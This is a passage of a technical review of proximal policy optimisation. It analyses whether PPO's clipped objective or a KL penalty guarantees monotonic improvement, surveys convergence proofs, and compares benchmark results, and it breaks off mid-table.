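The example would not work if the policy could set its action probabilities separately in each state. L^CLIP would then favour a probability of 0.6 for a and 0.6 for d, and the return would rise to 0.68. The new policy's average advantage would be positive in both states, which rules out a fall in return.

*Bounded Ratio Reinforcement Learning* (Ao, Chen et al., 2026) proves that, among policies whose ratios all stay between 1−ε and 1+ε, the one that maximises L^CPI always does at least as well as the old policy. In simple cases, this policy multiplies the probability of each action with an above-median value by 1+ε and of each other action by 1−ε. For the two-state task, the paper's formula gives an improvement of 0.23, which equals the rise from 0.45 to 0.68.

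Ao and colleagues note that a given network may be unable to represent that policy. This happens in the two-state task, where one parameter cannot both raise a and lower c. The network has to trade a gain in one state against a loss in the other, and the surrogate weighs the two using outdated visit counts. Trade-offs this stark are probably uncommon in large networks, which can separate states far better than a single parameter can. But large networks still share parameters between states, and no theorem rules out such trade-offs.

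### When the clipped objective is a true lower bound

If the change in visited states causes the failure, restoring the visit ratio that L^CPI sets to 1 should remove it. This ratio is easy to compute in the two-state task because state 2 can be reached only through action a. At q = 0.6, the ratio is 1.2, which increases the loss from state 2 from 0.10 to 0.12. The corrected surrogate then gives the true change of −0.01.

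Another way to apply the correction is to treat the whole episode as one action. There are three possible episodes, and each has a single ratio:

| Episode | Return | Advantage | Ratio at q = 0.6 | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b | −0.1 | −0.55 | 0.8 | −0.220 |
| a, then c | 0 | −0.45 | 1.44 | −0.162 |
| a, then d | 2 | +1.55 | 0.96 | +0.372 |

The contributions, weighted by the old probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, add up to −0.01. Clipping does not change this total, because the only ratio outside the range belongs to a bad episode that has become more common, and the minimum keeps that term unclipped. With episode-level ratios, the surrogate equals the true change, so the first meaning of "lower bound" implies the second. The clipped objective is then highest at q = 0.525, the best policy available.

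Wang, Sharifi and Fazlyab (2026) prove a guarantee of this kind for a robot control method in *Sample-Efficient Model Predictive Control via Proximal Policy Optimization*. The controller draws many complete sequences of control inputs, simulates each from the robot's current state, and shifts its sampling distribution toward the lower-cost sequences. It aims to reduce the free energy, an average of the costs that gives low-cost sequences extra weight. Each sequence is a single draw with one ratio, and every simulation starts from the same state, so there are no visit counts to go out of date.

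Wang and colleagues show that, with a suitably defined advantage, an update leaves the free energy unchanged or lowers it exactly when the average of ratio times advantage is at least zero. The clipped average is never larger than the unclipped one, so a clipped average of at least zero guarantees the same result without a KL penalty. The theorem assumes unlimited samples. They also note that their setting differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, where two policies generally visit different states.

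PPO does not use whole-episode ratios because they are very noisy. *Policy Optimization Through Approximate Importance Sampling* (2019) explains that the variance of a product of ratios grows exponentially with the number of steps. Suppose a policy moves from a 50–50 choice to 60–40 at every step. The ratio for one step has a variance of 0.04, but the product has a variance of about 50 over 100 steps and about 2,550 over 200. A few episodes would then dominate the batch.

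Keeping only the current action's ratio removes most of this noise but introduces the bias seen in the two-state task. Both *Policy Optimization Through Approximate Importance Sampling* and *Free Everywhere, Exact on Trees* (2026) study compromises between noise and bias, such as correcting only for the last few steps.

### Restoring the bound with a KL penalty

A penalty leaves the visit counts uncorrected and instead subtracts enough to cover the error. In the two-state task, the KL divergence from the old policy is the same in both states:

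KL = −½ · ln( 4q(1−q) )

An episode has 1.5 expected visits under the old policy, so the penalty summed over visits is 1.5β · KL. Summing multiplies both the surrogate and the penalty by 1.5, so β gives the penalty the same relative weight as in PPO's per-step average.

The divergence is always at least 2(q − 0.5)², so the penalty is at least 3β(q − 0.5)². The surrogate overestimates the true change by 2(q − 0.5)², so the penalty is at least as large as this error for every q if β ≥ 2/3. For a smaller β, the bound fails near q = 0.5, where the divergence is almost exactly 2(q − 0.5)².

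The results of maximising the unclipped surrogate minus this penalty are as follows.

| β | New q | New return | Valid lower bound? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.651 | 0.419 | No |
| 0.33 | 0.550 | 0.450 | No |
| 2/3 | 0.525 | 0.451 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.517 | 0.451 | Yes |
| 10 | 0.502 | 0.450 | Yes |

With β = 1, the return rises slightly and keeps rising with repeated updates, as q goes to 0.517, 0.522 and 0.524, approaching its best value from below. With β = 0.1, the return falls to 0.419, below the 0.44 from clipping alone, so a penalty that is too small does not guarantee improvement either. Adding the clip to the β = 0.1 penalty stops the policy at q = 0.6, but the return still falls to 0.44.

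For β between 0.33 and 2/3, the objective is not a valid lower bound, yet the update improves the return. A valid bound is sufficient for improvement but not necessary, so the fact that L^CLIP lacks one does not mean that a typical PPO update lowers the return.

Unlike clipping, the penalty also shrinks the step when the possible gain is small. If b lowers the reward by 0.01 instead of 0.1, the threshold for β stays at 2/3, because the error has not changed. The step becomes about ten times smaller, since the penalty grows with the square of the distance and soon outweighs a small gain. If d gives a reward of 4 instead of 2, however, the error doubles and β has to be at least 4/3. A valid penalty therefore has to follow the scale of the rewards, which the clip range does not depend on.

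We can derive the value 2/3 here because we know the whole task. But the general TRPO bound must hold for every task, and its coefficient becomes infinite without discounting. The example is also favourable because both states have the same divergence, so averaging over visits does not conceal a larger divergence at one of them.

Lascu and colleagues examine when such an average is enough in general. Their bound penalises the squared total variation distance, averaged over the old policy's state visits. It also requires that the states that become reachable when the policies diverge are not ones the old policy rarely visited. Without this condition, a large policy change in a rarely visited state would add little to the average, even though the new policy might visit that state often.

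By Pinsker's inequality, the same condition justifies a penalty on the average KL divergence, the form PPO uses. But with γ = 0.99 and rewards of up to 1, the bound's constants require a penalty coefficient β of at least 39,600, far above any value in the PPO paper.

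## What can still be proved about clipping alone

Some theorems about clipping without a KL penalty show that an update cannot lower the return, and others show that training eventually converges, but they all apply to an idealized version of the PPO that engineers run. Their assumptions matter as much as their conclusions, because some assumptions rule out the problem that lowered the return in the two-state task.

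### If every ratio stays in the clip range

Suppose the ratio lies between 1−ε and 1+ε for every action in every state, including those missing from the batch. Clipping does not enforce this, but the assumption shows the most that a clip range could achieve.

The total variation distance in a state is half the average distance of the ratio from 1, an identity that Xie uses to connect clipping with trust regions:

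TV = ½ · E[ |r − 1| ] ≤ ε/2

The KL divergence has a limit too. The new probabilities add up to 1, so the ratios average exactly 1 under the old policy. The divergence is therefore largest when half of the old policy's probability has a ratio of 1+ε and the other half has 1−ε:

KL(π_old ‖ π_new) ≤ −½ · ln(1 − ε²) ≈ ε²/2

With ε = 0.2, the total variation distance is at most 0.1, and the KL divergence is at most about 0.02 in either direction.

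These limits can go into the total-variation bound that Achiam and colleagues proved, where the penalty on the surrogate is 2γm/(1−γ) times the average total variation distance. The factor m is the new policy's largest average advantage, in absolute value, in any state, and the assumption about ratios keeps it small. The old policy's average advantage is zero, so the new policy's average is E[(r − 1) · A], which is at most ε · max|A|. If max|A| = 1, the penalty is at most

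2γε/(1−γ) · ε/2 = γε²/(1−γ)

or 99ε² when γ = 0.99. By the same reasoning, the surrogate gain L^CPI is at most ε.

| Clip range ε | Largest possible gain | Worst-case penalty | Best guarantee per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.96 | −3.76 |
| 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.0396 | −0.0196 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.0099 | +0.0001 |
| 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.0025 | +0.0025 |

A positive guarantee requires 99ε² < ε, so ε must be below 1/99, or about 1%. Even this threshold is optimistic, because the gain reaches ε only if the advantages have size 1 in every visited state. If they are typically a tenth as large as in the worst state, the threshold drops to about 0.1%. The usual clipping range of 0.2 could meet the condition only with γ below 0.83, which means looking about six steps ahead.

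Such narrow ranges would make learning very slow. If both ratios in the two-action state had to stay within 0.5% of 1, the policy would need about 320 rounds to raise the probability of choosing left from 50% to 90%. With a limit of 20%, it would need eight rounds.

Real training breaks the assumption in two ways. First, the clip acts only on sampled actions. Xie cites a theorem that, with three or more actions or with a Gaussian policy, the KL divergence in a state can be arbitrarily large while the sampled action's ratio stays within the clip range. For example, suppose three actions each start with probability one third. If the sampled action keeps its probability while the other two move to 0.001 and about 0.666, the sampled ratio is 1 but the divergence is 1.7. Xie notes that this is an extreme, single-sample case, and that over a large batch the average of |r − 1| does track the total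 variation distance.

Second, maximising L^CLIP can push ratios outside the clip range even when every action is sampled. Suppose the policy in the two-action state goes left 60% of the time and left is still the better choice. L^CLIP rises until the probability of left reaches 72%, a ratio of 1.2. The probability of right has then fallen from 40% to 28%, a ratio of 0.7, which is below the lower limit of 0.8, and the KL divergence is 0.033. L^CLIP is flat from 72% to 100%, so a policy that never goes right has the same L^CLIP value, even though its KL divergence is infinite.

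### The claim that clipping implies a KL limit

In *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, Li and colleagues (2026) score each step of an AI agent's work by the logarithm of the trained model's probability divided by the reference policy's. Their derivation assumes training with a reference KL penalty, so they need a separate argument for models trained with clipping alone. They argue that clipping keeps a language model near its reference policy. Their proposition is that if the optimisation keeps every ratio within ε of 1, the KL divergence is at most about ε²/2.

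The arithmetic is right, but the condition does not describe clipped training. The proposition requires every ratio to stay in range, and it also defines the ratio against the reference policy. The clip compares the new policy with the old one, which changes with every batch. In the two-action state, if each of three rounds stops where L^CLIP first becomes flat, the probability of left rises from 50% to 60%, 72% and 86.4%. The KL divergence from the starting policy, in the order that Oh and colleagues use, is then 0.30, about 15 times the supposed limit.

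The formula also applies to only one token at a time. The divergence between two models over a whole response is the sum of the expected divergences at its tokens, so 500 tokens at 0.02 each would give 10. Oh and colleagues report good results for their scores on four model families, and the scores may well be useful, but their argument depends on a KL limit that clipping does not provide.

### Mirror learning and state-by-state improvement

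Kuba, Schroeder de Witt and Foerster (2022), in *Mirror Learning*, prove monotonic improvement for the clipped objective without assuming anything about the size of the ratios. They first rewrite the clip as a penalty:

L^CLIP = L^CPI − E[ max(0, (r − clip(r)) · A) ]

where clip(r) is the ratio after clipping. The subtracted term, which they call a drift, removes the part of a gain that lies beyond the clip range. With an advantage of +1 and a ratio of 1.3, it is 0.1. The drift is never negative. It is zero at the old policy, where its gradient is zero as well.

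Their theorem covers any penalty with these properties. If every update exactly maximises the penalised objective over all possible policies, the return never falls, and it converges to the best achievable return. The argument for a single update has four steps:

1. The old policy scores zero in every state, because its advantages average to zero and its drift is zero.
2. The candidate policies include every combination of action probabilities across states. Changing the policy in one state leaves the other states' terms unchanged, so the maximum of the total is also the maximum in each state.
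3. That maximum is at least zero. The new policy's average advantage in each state is therefore at least as large as the drift, and so cannot be negative.
4. By the performance difference identity, the return therefore cannot fall.

The second step rules out the trade-off that caused the problem in the two-state task, where the policy accepted a loss in state 2 for a slightly larger gain in state 1. If the policy can change its choice in each state separately, it scores higher by keeping its old choice in state 2. Outdated visit counts then do no harm, because they matter only when a gain in one state must offset a loss in another.

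A neural network shares its parameters across states, so step 2 fails in real training. PPO also estimates the advantages from a finite batch and stops after a fixed number of gradient steps, well short of an exact maximum. *Discovered Policy Optimisation* (2022) lists PPO as a valid instance of mirror learning but describes the practical version as an approximation that uses sample averages and gradient ascent.

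The theorem does not explain why clipping helps, because a drift of zero also satisfies its conditions. Kuba and colleagues note that this choice gives classical policy iteration, which switches immediately to the highest-value action in every state. The unclipped surrogate therefore has the same guarantee as L^CLIP, even though it produced a policy worse than random behaviour on one simulated robot. Any benefit from clipping must involve factors the theorem leaves out, such as noisy advantages and shared parameters.

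Kuba and colleagues also use the theorem to explain why PPO's adaptive KL penalty did poorly in practice. A penalty with a fixed β is a valid drift, but the rule that rescales β makes the penalty jump, which violates a continuity condition. This explanation is not very convincing for individual updates, because β is already set when a round begins and the four steps above still apply to that round. Continuity is needed only to prove convergence to the best return.

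Their experiments used a one-step game, a five-state game and a five-by-five grid, with one random seed each. The return rose steadily in all three. They tested four drifts (KL divergence, two squared distances and zero), but not the one that corresponds to clipping.

### Clipping as a KL term with a coefficient for each sample

Colletti and Holzinger obtain the same non-negative penalty in an appendix. In symbols, their gradient identity is

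∇L^CLIP = ∇E[ r · A + b · log π_new(a | s) ]

The coefficient b (β in the paper) is −r · A for samples whose gradient the clip removes and zero for all others. The program treats b as a constant when it computes the gradient. The log term then cancels the surrogate's contribution because ∇r = r · ∇log π_new.

The log term links this expression to KL divergence. Apart from a constant, subtracting β · KL(π_old ‖ π_new) is the same as adding the old policy's average of β · log π_new. An ordinary KL penalty therefore has one positive coefficient for all samples. The coefficient b varies, and its sign depends on the advantage:

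| Advantage | Ratio | b | Effect of the log term on the sampled action |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.3 | −1.3 | Lowers its probability |
| +1 | 0.7 | 0 | None |
| −1 | 1.3 | 0 | None |
| −1 | 0.7 | +0.7 | Raises its probability |

In the top row, b has the opposite sign to a KL penalty's coefficient, so the log term no longer penalizes divergence in the usual sense. KL divergence is guaranteed to be non-negative only when every sample has the same weight. Each sample contributes −ln r, which is −0.26 when the ratio r is 1.3, so a sum that weights samples differently can be negative.

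The identity cannot restore the lower bound on performance. The two forms of the objective have the same gradient everywhere, so they produce the same updates, including the one that lowered the return from 0.45 to 0.44 in the two-state task. The surrogate overestimated the change in return by 0.02 in that example. All the ratios stayed within the clip range, so b was zero for every sample and the log term subtracted nothing to correct the overestimate.

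A per-sample coefficient with a different shape might do better. Colletti and Holzinger suggest several, including one that changes gradually at the edge of the clip range, but they leave open which shapes would preserve monotonic improvement.

### Convergence proofs

An algorithm can converge without monotonic improvement, since the return may dip along the way. Global convergence means reaching the best possible policy. Convergence to a stationary point is weaker, because it only requires the gradient of the return to approach zero, which can also happen at a mediocre policy that no small change would improve.

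#### Global convergence with a KL penalty

The KL-penalised version had a proof of global convergence before the clipped version did. In *Neural Proximal/Trust Region Policy Optimization Attains Globally Optimal Policy*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2019) proved that one variant converges to the best policy at a sublinear rate, meaning that the remaining gap shrinks more slowly than exponentially. They analysed it as a form of mirror descent, a standard optimisation method, using networks that are overparametrised, or wide enough to follow the ideal updates closely.

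A KL penalty suits this analysis because it gives each update a formula. With the divergence in the reverse order, KL(π_new ‖ π_old), the best new policy in a state is

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_old(a | s) · exp( A(s, a) / β )

In the two-action state with β = 1, the formula raises the probability of left from 50% to 88%. It gives a single policy, which depends on the size of every advantage. L^CLIP has a flat top, so more than one policy can maximize it.

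*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* notes that most of the theory uses the reverse order, KL(π_new ‖ π_old), whereas the PPO paper's penalty uses KL(π_old ‖ π_new). It also notes that the assumptions in the proof by Liu and colleagues hold only for certain families of policies.

#### Global convergence with clipping

*PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (Huang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2023) gave the first proofs that a version of PPO with clipping converges to a global optimum. One theorem covers a policy stored as a table, with a separate probability for every action in every state. The algorithm is given the exact advantages and updates the table by multiplying each probability by an exponential factor and rescaling. The value of every state then converges to its optimum with probability one, though the theorem gives no rate.

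Their second theorem covers an algorithm that uses neural networks. In each round, the algorithm first computes a target policy directly in terms of probabilities, taking K multiplicative steps on the clipped objective. It then trains a wide two-layer network to reproduce that target. After T rounds, the best policy so far is within a constant times 1/√T of the optimum. The theorem does not cover the last policy, which may be worse.

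Ordinary PPO follows the gradient of L^CLIP without a target policy. Because states share the network's parameters, a step that helps in one state can hurt in another. The two-part version sets a target policy separately in each state and trains the network to copy it, so shared parameters matter only through the copying error. The proof assumes wide networks and enough training to make this error small. Mirror learning similarly avoids trade-offs between states by allowing any combination of action probabilities.

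Huang and colleagues were surprised to find that the clip range affects only the constant in front of the 1/√T convergence rate. At the first of the K steps, all ratios are 1, so the clip removes nothing. ε determines how many of the later steps take effect, but not how large they are. The rate comes from the step size, which the proof makes smaller when T is larger. The theorem therefore shows that clipping is compatible with convergence, but not that clipping causes it.

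*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* found that clipped PPO could settle on an inferior action in a simple problem where KL-penalised PPO has a convergence guarantee. The clipped policy became less and less likely to sample the best action. Huang and colleagues' results don't contradict this finding, because their assumptions rule out such a failure. Their first theorem requires the data to include every action in every state infinitely often, and their second algorithm draws actions uniformly at random when it trains the policy network. PPO normally learns only from actions that its own policy picks.

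A 2025 analysis proves that PPO with clipping converges to the global optimum at a faster, linear rate. It assumes exact gradients and a softmax policy, and its objective also includes a KL regulariser, so the result does not cover clipping alone.

#### Stationary points and small steps

Proofs of convergence to a stationary point are closer to how PPO is used in practice, because they allow gradient steps on shared parameters. Jin, Li and Wang (2024) proved this kind of convergence for the clipped objective in *On Stationary Point Convergence of PPO-Clip*, up to a bias from errors in the estimated advantages.

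*An Approximate Ascent Approach To Prove Convergence of PPO* makes the role of batch reuse explicit. The first gradient step on each batch follows the true gradient of the return, and the error in later steps grows at most in proportion to the distance from the old parameters. With exact gradients, C batches, K steps per batch and a small enough step size η, the smallest squared gradient reached during training is at most

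2Δ / (ηCK) + η² · (K−1)(2K−1) · R²G² / 6

Here Δ is the initial gap to the best return, R measures how fast the error grows with distance, and G is an upper bound on the size of each gradient. The first term shrinks as training continues, but the second does not. The second term is zero for K = 1, when PPO never reuses a batch. Raising K from 10 to 80 at the same step size makes the first term eight times smaller and the second about 73 times larger.

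This theorem relies mostly on the steps being small. After K steps, the parameters have moved by at most ηKG, which keeps the error small whatever the clip range. By contrast, when each round of the two-state task maximised L^CLIP fully, q kept jumping around its best value instead of settling there. The theorem also simplifies the clip by removing the gradient of every sample outside the range, including those that have moved in the wrong direction.

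*A Closed-Loop Non-Asymptotic Convergence Analysis of PPO with Learned Critics and Clipping* (Su, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models more of practical PPO, such as a value function that learns alongside the policy from the same reused data. However, it assumes that the average KL divergence from the old policy stays below a budget κ at every gradient step. Clipping does not ensure this, so the proof covers only training runs that stay within that budget.

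Their bound on the squared gradient has an error that does not vanish with more training unless κ shrinks too. The part due to clipping is proportional to

κ · (1 + 1/ε)²

For a given κ, the factor (1 + 1/ε)² is 36 at ε = 0.2 and 121 at ε = 0.1. A narrower clip range can remove more of the samples' gradients at the same divergence and so distort the update more. The factor only affects the upper limit on this distortion, and Su and colleagues caution that the actual distortion need not rise as the limit does. They suggest stopping a round early when the KL divergence becomes too large, though a rough check on the batch does not prove that the true average KL is within the budget. Their theorem also requires every relevant action to keep a minimum probability, and they state that it does not cover unrestricted neural-network PPO.

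The robot controller of Wang and colleagues needs no such budget, because its visit counts cannot become outdated. The smallest squared gradient of its objective over K updates falls in proportion to 1/K. The proof assumes unlimited samples and a Gaussian sampling distribution with a fixed spread.

### Variants designed to recover a guarantee

Some researchers have changed the objective instead of looking for better proofs about the clip. Xie's Simple Policy Optimization (SPO) replaces the flat part of L^CLIP with a curve:

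L^SPO = E[ r · A − |A|/(2ε) · (r − 1)² ]

For an action with a positive advantage, each term of the SPO objective peaks at a ratio of 1+ε and then falls, so the gradient pulls the ratio back once it exceeds 1+ε. With ε = 0.2 and an advantage of +1, the slope at a ratio of 1.3 is −0.5, whereas the clipped objective's slope there is zero. Xie derives the SPO objective from the total-variation bound, with a limit on the average of |r − 1|. But the coefficient 1/(2ε) does not grow with the horizon as the bound's penalty does, so at ordinary settings SPO does not guarantee improvement, although it controls the ratios better than clipping does.

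Lascu and colleagues start from their bound with the averaged squared total variation distance. The usual mirror-descent proofs need a smooth penalty with a particular structure, but total variation distance has a kink where the two policies are equal. They therefore replace the averaged squared distance with a larger quantity based on squared differences in probability, from the Fisher–Rao geometry, a way of measuring distances between distributions. When the policy is a finite table, the resulting update, FR-PPO, projects to the nearest valid set of probabilities in each state.

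In the two-state task, the total variation distance is |q − 0.5| in both states, and the surrogate's error is 2(q − 0.5)². A penalty of 4/3 times the squared distance, summed over the 1.5 expected visits, therefore equals the error. With two actions per state, the Fisher–Rao quantity is a fixed multiple of the squared distance, so it is also proportional to the error. The objectives give the following results when starting from q = 0.5, where the return is 0.450.

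| Objective | New q | New return |
|---|---|---|
| L^CLIP, ε = 0.2 | 0.600 | 0.440 |
| SPO, ε = 0.2 | 0.505 | 0.450 |
| L^CPI with squared-distance penalty | 0.525 | 0.451 |

SPO raises the return by about 0.0004 before rounding. Its objective is a valid lower bound here because the episode has at most two steps. The coefficient of 4/3 is also specific to this task, and a coefficient valid for every task must be far larger when the horizon is long.

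Wang and Yang's *ExO-PPO* reuses data from the last M policies. Its version of the total-variation bound compares the new policy's return with the average return of those M policies, rather than with the return of the latest one. If the last three policies had returns of 10, 12 and 14, a new policy with a return of 13 would beat their average of 12 and still be worse than the latest one. In training, *ExO-PPO* uses a modified form of clipping instead of maximising the bound itself.

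Of these variants, FR-PPO has the most complete theory. Lascu and colleagues prove monotonic improvement and convergence for exact updates when the policy can be set freely in each state. They extend the convergence result to a class of linear policies, up to an error that depends on how well the class can represent the ideal update. Neither result covers neural networks. On standard tasks, a sample-based version of FR-PPO performed about as well as PPO.

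## Benchmark experiments with and without the penalty

Theory doesn't settle whether PPO trains worse without the KL penalty, so the question has to be tested experimentally. The obvious test is to compare the returns of policies trained with both the clip and the penalty to those of policies trained with the clip alone. Many published comparisons instead test the clip alone against the penalty alone. This helps an engineer choose between the two, but it doesn't show whether adding the penalty to the clip improves returns.

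### The origin of the "no harm" claim

Schulman and colleagues, who developed PPO, published no results for the clip and the penalty together, though some accounts credit them with finding that dropping the penalty makes no difference.

"Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms" compares the clip alone, the penalty alone and neither on seven simulated robot tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Each setting had three training runs per task, each with a different random seed and a million steps of experience, for a total of 21 runs. A run's score is its average return over the last 100 episodes, rescaled so that a random policy scores 0 and the best result on that task scores 1.

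| Objective | Average score for each setting |
|---|---|
| Clip alone | 0.76 (ε = 0.1), 0.82 (ε = 0.2), 0.70 (ε = 0.3) |
| Adaptive KL penalty alone | 0.68 (target 0.003), 0.74 (target 0.01), 0.71 (target 0.03) |
| Fixed KL penalty alone | 0.62 (β = 0.3), 0.71 (β = 1), 0.72 (β = 3), 0.69 (β = 10) |
| Neither | −0.39 |

The claim that dropping the penalty does "no harm" may come from how some derivations present PPO. They start with an objective that combines the clip and the penalty, then delete the penalty, which can make the developers' preference for the clip look like the result of that deletion. The scores support a narrower claim, that an engineer who wants to use only one of the two does no worse by choosing the clip.

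Even that result is less clear than the ranking suggests. The best clip setting scores 0.08 higher than the best penalty setting, but changing ε from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the clip's score by 0.12, which puts it below four of the seven penalty settings. The paper doesn't report the spread between seeds or the score for each task. Because the scores are averaged over seven tasks, a lead of 0.56 on one task could account for the whole 0.08.

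The score of −0.39 is negative because of the worse-than-random result mentioned earlier, on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. If the other six tasks averaged between 0 and 1, HalfCheetah's average was between about −2.7 and −8.7. Training without any limit therefore did far worse than random on one task, but it may have been tolerable on several others.

The KL penalty alone was good enough for demanding work at the time. Schulman and colleagues note that Heess and colleagues used its adaptive version in 2017 to teach simulated three-dimensional robots to move around.

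### Adding a penalty to the clipped objective

Andrychowicz, Raichuk and colleagues (2020) directly compared training with and without the penalty in *What Matters In On-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* At Google Research, they built a training program with more than 50 adjustable design choices and trained over 250,000 agents to test them. One group of experiments tested regularisers, extra terms in the objective that restrain the policy.

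The baseline was PPO with the clip at ε = 0.2 and no regulariser. The lower limit of the clip range was 1/(1+ε), or about 0.83, instead of 0.8. The program collected 2,048 steps of experience per round and went over them ten times in minibatches of 64. Each batch therefore received 320 gradient steps, which gave a penalty many updates in which to take effect.

They tried five regularisers:

| Regulariser | Intended effect |
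|---|---|
| KL(π_old ‖ π_new) | Stops action probabilities from falling too fast |
| KL(π_new ‖ π_old) | Stops action probabilities from rising too fast |
| Decoupled KL(π_old ‖ π_new) | Limits changes in the mean and the spread of the actions separately |
| KL from a fixed standard Gaussian | Keeps the policy trying all actions |
| Entropy | Keeps the policy's choices varied |

The terms in the first three rows compare the current policy with the old policy. The KL term in the fourth row compares the policy with a fixed distribution, as the reference KL penalty does in language-model training, but here it is used to encourage exploration.

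Each regulariser came in two forms, a penalty with a fixed coefficient and a soft constraint with a threshold. For the soft constraint, the program raised the coefficient after every gradient step if the divergence was above the threshold and lowered it otherwise. PPO's own adaptive rule is similar but changes its coefficient β only once per round.

#### Sample sizes and scoring

Andrychowicz and colleagues used five MuJoCo tasks: Hopper, Walker2d, HalfCheetah, Ant and Humanoid. For each task, they drew 4,000 configurations at random and trained three agents with each, for a total of 60,000 agents. Each configuration was equally likely to have no regulariser, a penalty or a constraint, so each task had about 1,333 of each kind. With five regularisers, about 267 configurations per task tested each one as a penalty and about 267 tested it as a constraint. The learning rate also varied over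 a hundredfold range.

An agent's score was its average return over all of training, which rewards fast learning. A configuration's score was the median score of its three agents. The researchers compared regularisers by the 95th percentile of their configuration scores, which they describe as roughly what an engineer could expect after trying 20 random configurations and keeping the best.

#### The result

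On four of the five tasks, Andrychowicz and colleagues found no evidence that any regulariser helped significantly. On HalfCheetah, all the constraints helped, and the entropy constraint helped most.

They show the effects of individual regularisers only in plots, but their summary statistics give a rough idea of how large the effects are overall. A separate group of experiments started from the same baseline, used no regulariser and varied the optimiser's settings. The 95th percentiles over all configurations in each group were as follows.

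| Task | Regulariser experiments | Optimiser experiments | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 2,600 | 2,388 | +9% |
| HalfCheetah | 1,870 | 1,124 | +66% |
| Hopper | 1,707 | 1,728 | −1% |
| Humanoid | 2,832 | 2,726 | +4% |
| Walker2d | 814 | 797 | +2% |

The comparison is loose because the two groups also differ in their optimiser settings, but it fits the reported pattern of a large difference on HalfCheetah and small ones elsewhere. HalfCheetah also responds strongly to other choices. Its 95th percentile reached 1,673 when the researchers varied batch sizes and the number of parallel simulations, again without a regulariser.

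The improvement on HalfCheetah probably has little to do with staying near the old policy. The entropy constraint and the constraint toward a fixed Gaussian also helped, though neither refers to the old policy. Changing the threshold made little difference, even across KL thresholds from 0.005 to 0.08. Andrychowicz and colleagues infer that the benefit came from the high initial strength of the constraints, before the program had adjusted their coefficients.

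#### Is the penalty redundant?

Andrychowicz and colleagues conjecture that KL terms did not help because the clip already enforces a trust region. They did not test this. A test would vary the clip and the penalty together, since if the conjecture is right, the penalty should become useful once ε is very large or the clip is removed. They varied ε only in other experiments, where no agent had a KL penalty.

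Another group of experiments shows that some limit on how far the policy moves is necessary. The researchers compared the clipped objective with five other policy objectives, using 2,000 configurations per task. The clipped objective did best on four tasks and was among the best on HalfCheetah. The plain policy gradient and V-trace, a method that caps the ratios but does not hold the policy near the old one, did worse on every task. The researchers attribute this to data that no longer matches the policy, for example after several passes over the same batch. The conjecture that a second limit on top of the clip is unnecessary could still be true.

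The fixed penalties in the regulariser experiments were a weak test of that idea. The coefficients on the ordinary KL terms ranged from 0.003 to 1. In the earlier two-action state, where the advantages are +1 and −1, the penalty stops the policy before the clip does only when β exceeds 4.8. The baseline also did not rescale advantages to a standard size, so a coefficient of 1 is even weaker on tasks with large advantages. These penalties may have had little effect except after an overshoot.

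The constraints were a stronger test. The program could raise their coefficients as high as a million, and the lowest KL threshold, 0.005, is a quarter of the divergence that Schulman and colleagues measured after the first clipped update on Hopper. A policy under that constraint should have taken noticeably smaller steps than the clip alone allows. Since even that constraint did not help outside HalfCheetah, oversized updates were probably not hurting the performance of the clipped policies much on these tasks.

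### The penalty in place of the clip

Comparisons of clipping alone with the penalty alone give only indirect evidence about whether PPO needs the penalty in addition to clipping. If each is enough by itself on some task, using both may well add little. If one does much better, the two limits must differ in some way that matters, and combining them might produce different results from either alone.

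#### Gaussian and Beta policies

*Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization*, which also constructs problems where clipping fails, repeated the comparison on eight MuJoCo tasks with ten runs each. One version used clipping with ε = 0.2 and no penalty. The other used a KL penalty with β = 3 and in effect turned clipping off by setting its threshold to 100 million.

The result depended on the distribution from which the policy draws its actions. Most programs for robot control use a Gaussian distribution, which has no upper or lower limit, so the simulator has to cut off actions outside the permitted range. A Beta distribution stays within a fixed interval. Clipping kept an advantage with Gaussian policies, but *Revisiting Design Choices in Proximal Policy Optimization* reports that the penalty did as well or better on most tasks with Beta policies.

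Humanoid was the exception. It is by far the largest of the eight tasks, with 376 numbers per state and 17 per action, and the researchers suggest the penalty may need different settings there.

The difference may arise because a narrow Gaussian policy produces very large gradients for actions far from its mean, so a few samples can change the policy a lot in one step. A Beta policy weights the sampled actions more evenly. Whether clipping or the KL penalty works better may therefore depend on the policy's action distribution, which is a separate design choice.

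The policy distribution and reward scaling can matter more than the choice between clipping and a KL penalty. Switching from Gaussian to Beta policies doubled the return on Humanoid, and rescaling the rewards more than doubled it on Humanoid, Walker2d and Hopper. Reversing the order of the policies in the KL penalty made no significant difference, because the two divergences were almost identical throughout training.

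#### Games with images

Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020), including PPO developers John Schulman and Oleg Klimov, compared clipping with a KL penalty in *Phasic Policy Gradient*. They used Procgen, a set of 16 varied games in which the agent sees images. Their algorithm, PPG, alternates between training the policy with PPO's clipped objective and training the policy network to predict values as well. The second phase teaches the network useful features.

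"Phasic Policy Gradient" reports an experiment that replaced the clip in the algorithm's first phase with a fixed KL penalty. With β = 1, chosen after a search over coefficients, the penalty performed "remarkably similarly to clipping". The second phase trains the network to predict values and has no surrogate to clip, so in both versions only a separate KL term keeps the policy's behaviour steady during that phase.

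Cobbe and colleagues suspect that clipping, or an adaptive penalty, matters more when rewards are poorly scaled. In their own experiments, they rescaled rewards so that returns had a variance of about 1. This particularly helps a fixed penalty coefficient β, because the right β depends on the scale of the rewards, unlike the right clip range.

PPG also leaves little policy drift for clipping or a KL penalty to limit, because a single pass over each batch gives the policy less time to move away from the old one. The researchers found that one pass was optimal or close to it for the policy in almost every game. They concluded that ordinary PPO, for which three passes worked best, gains from the extra passes mainly because they train the value function. Andrychowicz and colleagues found several passes crucial on MuJoCo, but they did not vary the number of passes separately for the policy and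 the value function.

#### A large gap on Ant

Colletti and Holzinger tested the two limits on five MuJoCo tasks and two simpler tasks, CartPole and LunarLander, with five seeds each. The adaptive penalty had a target divergence of 0.02, which roughly corresponds to ε = 0.2. The final returns below are means and standard deviations over the seeds.

| Task | Clip, ε = 0.2 | Fixed penalty, β = 1 | Adaptive penalty |
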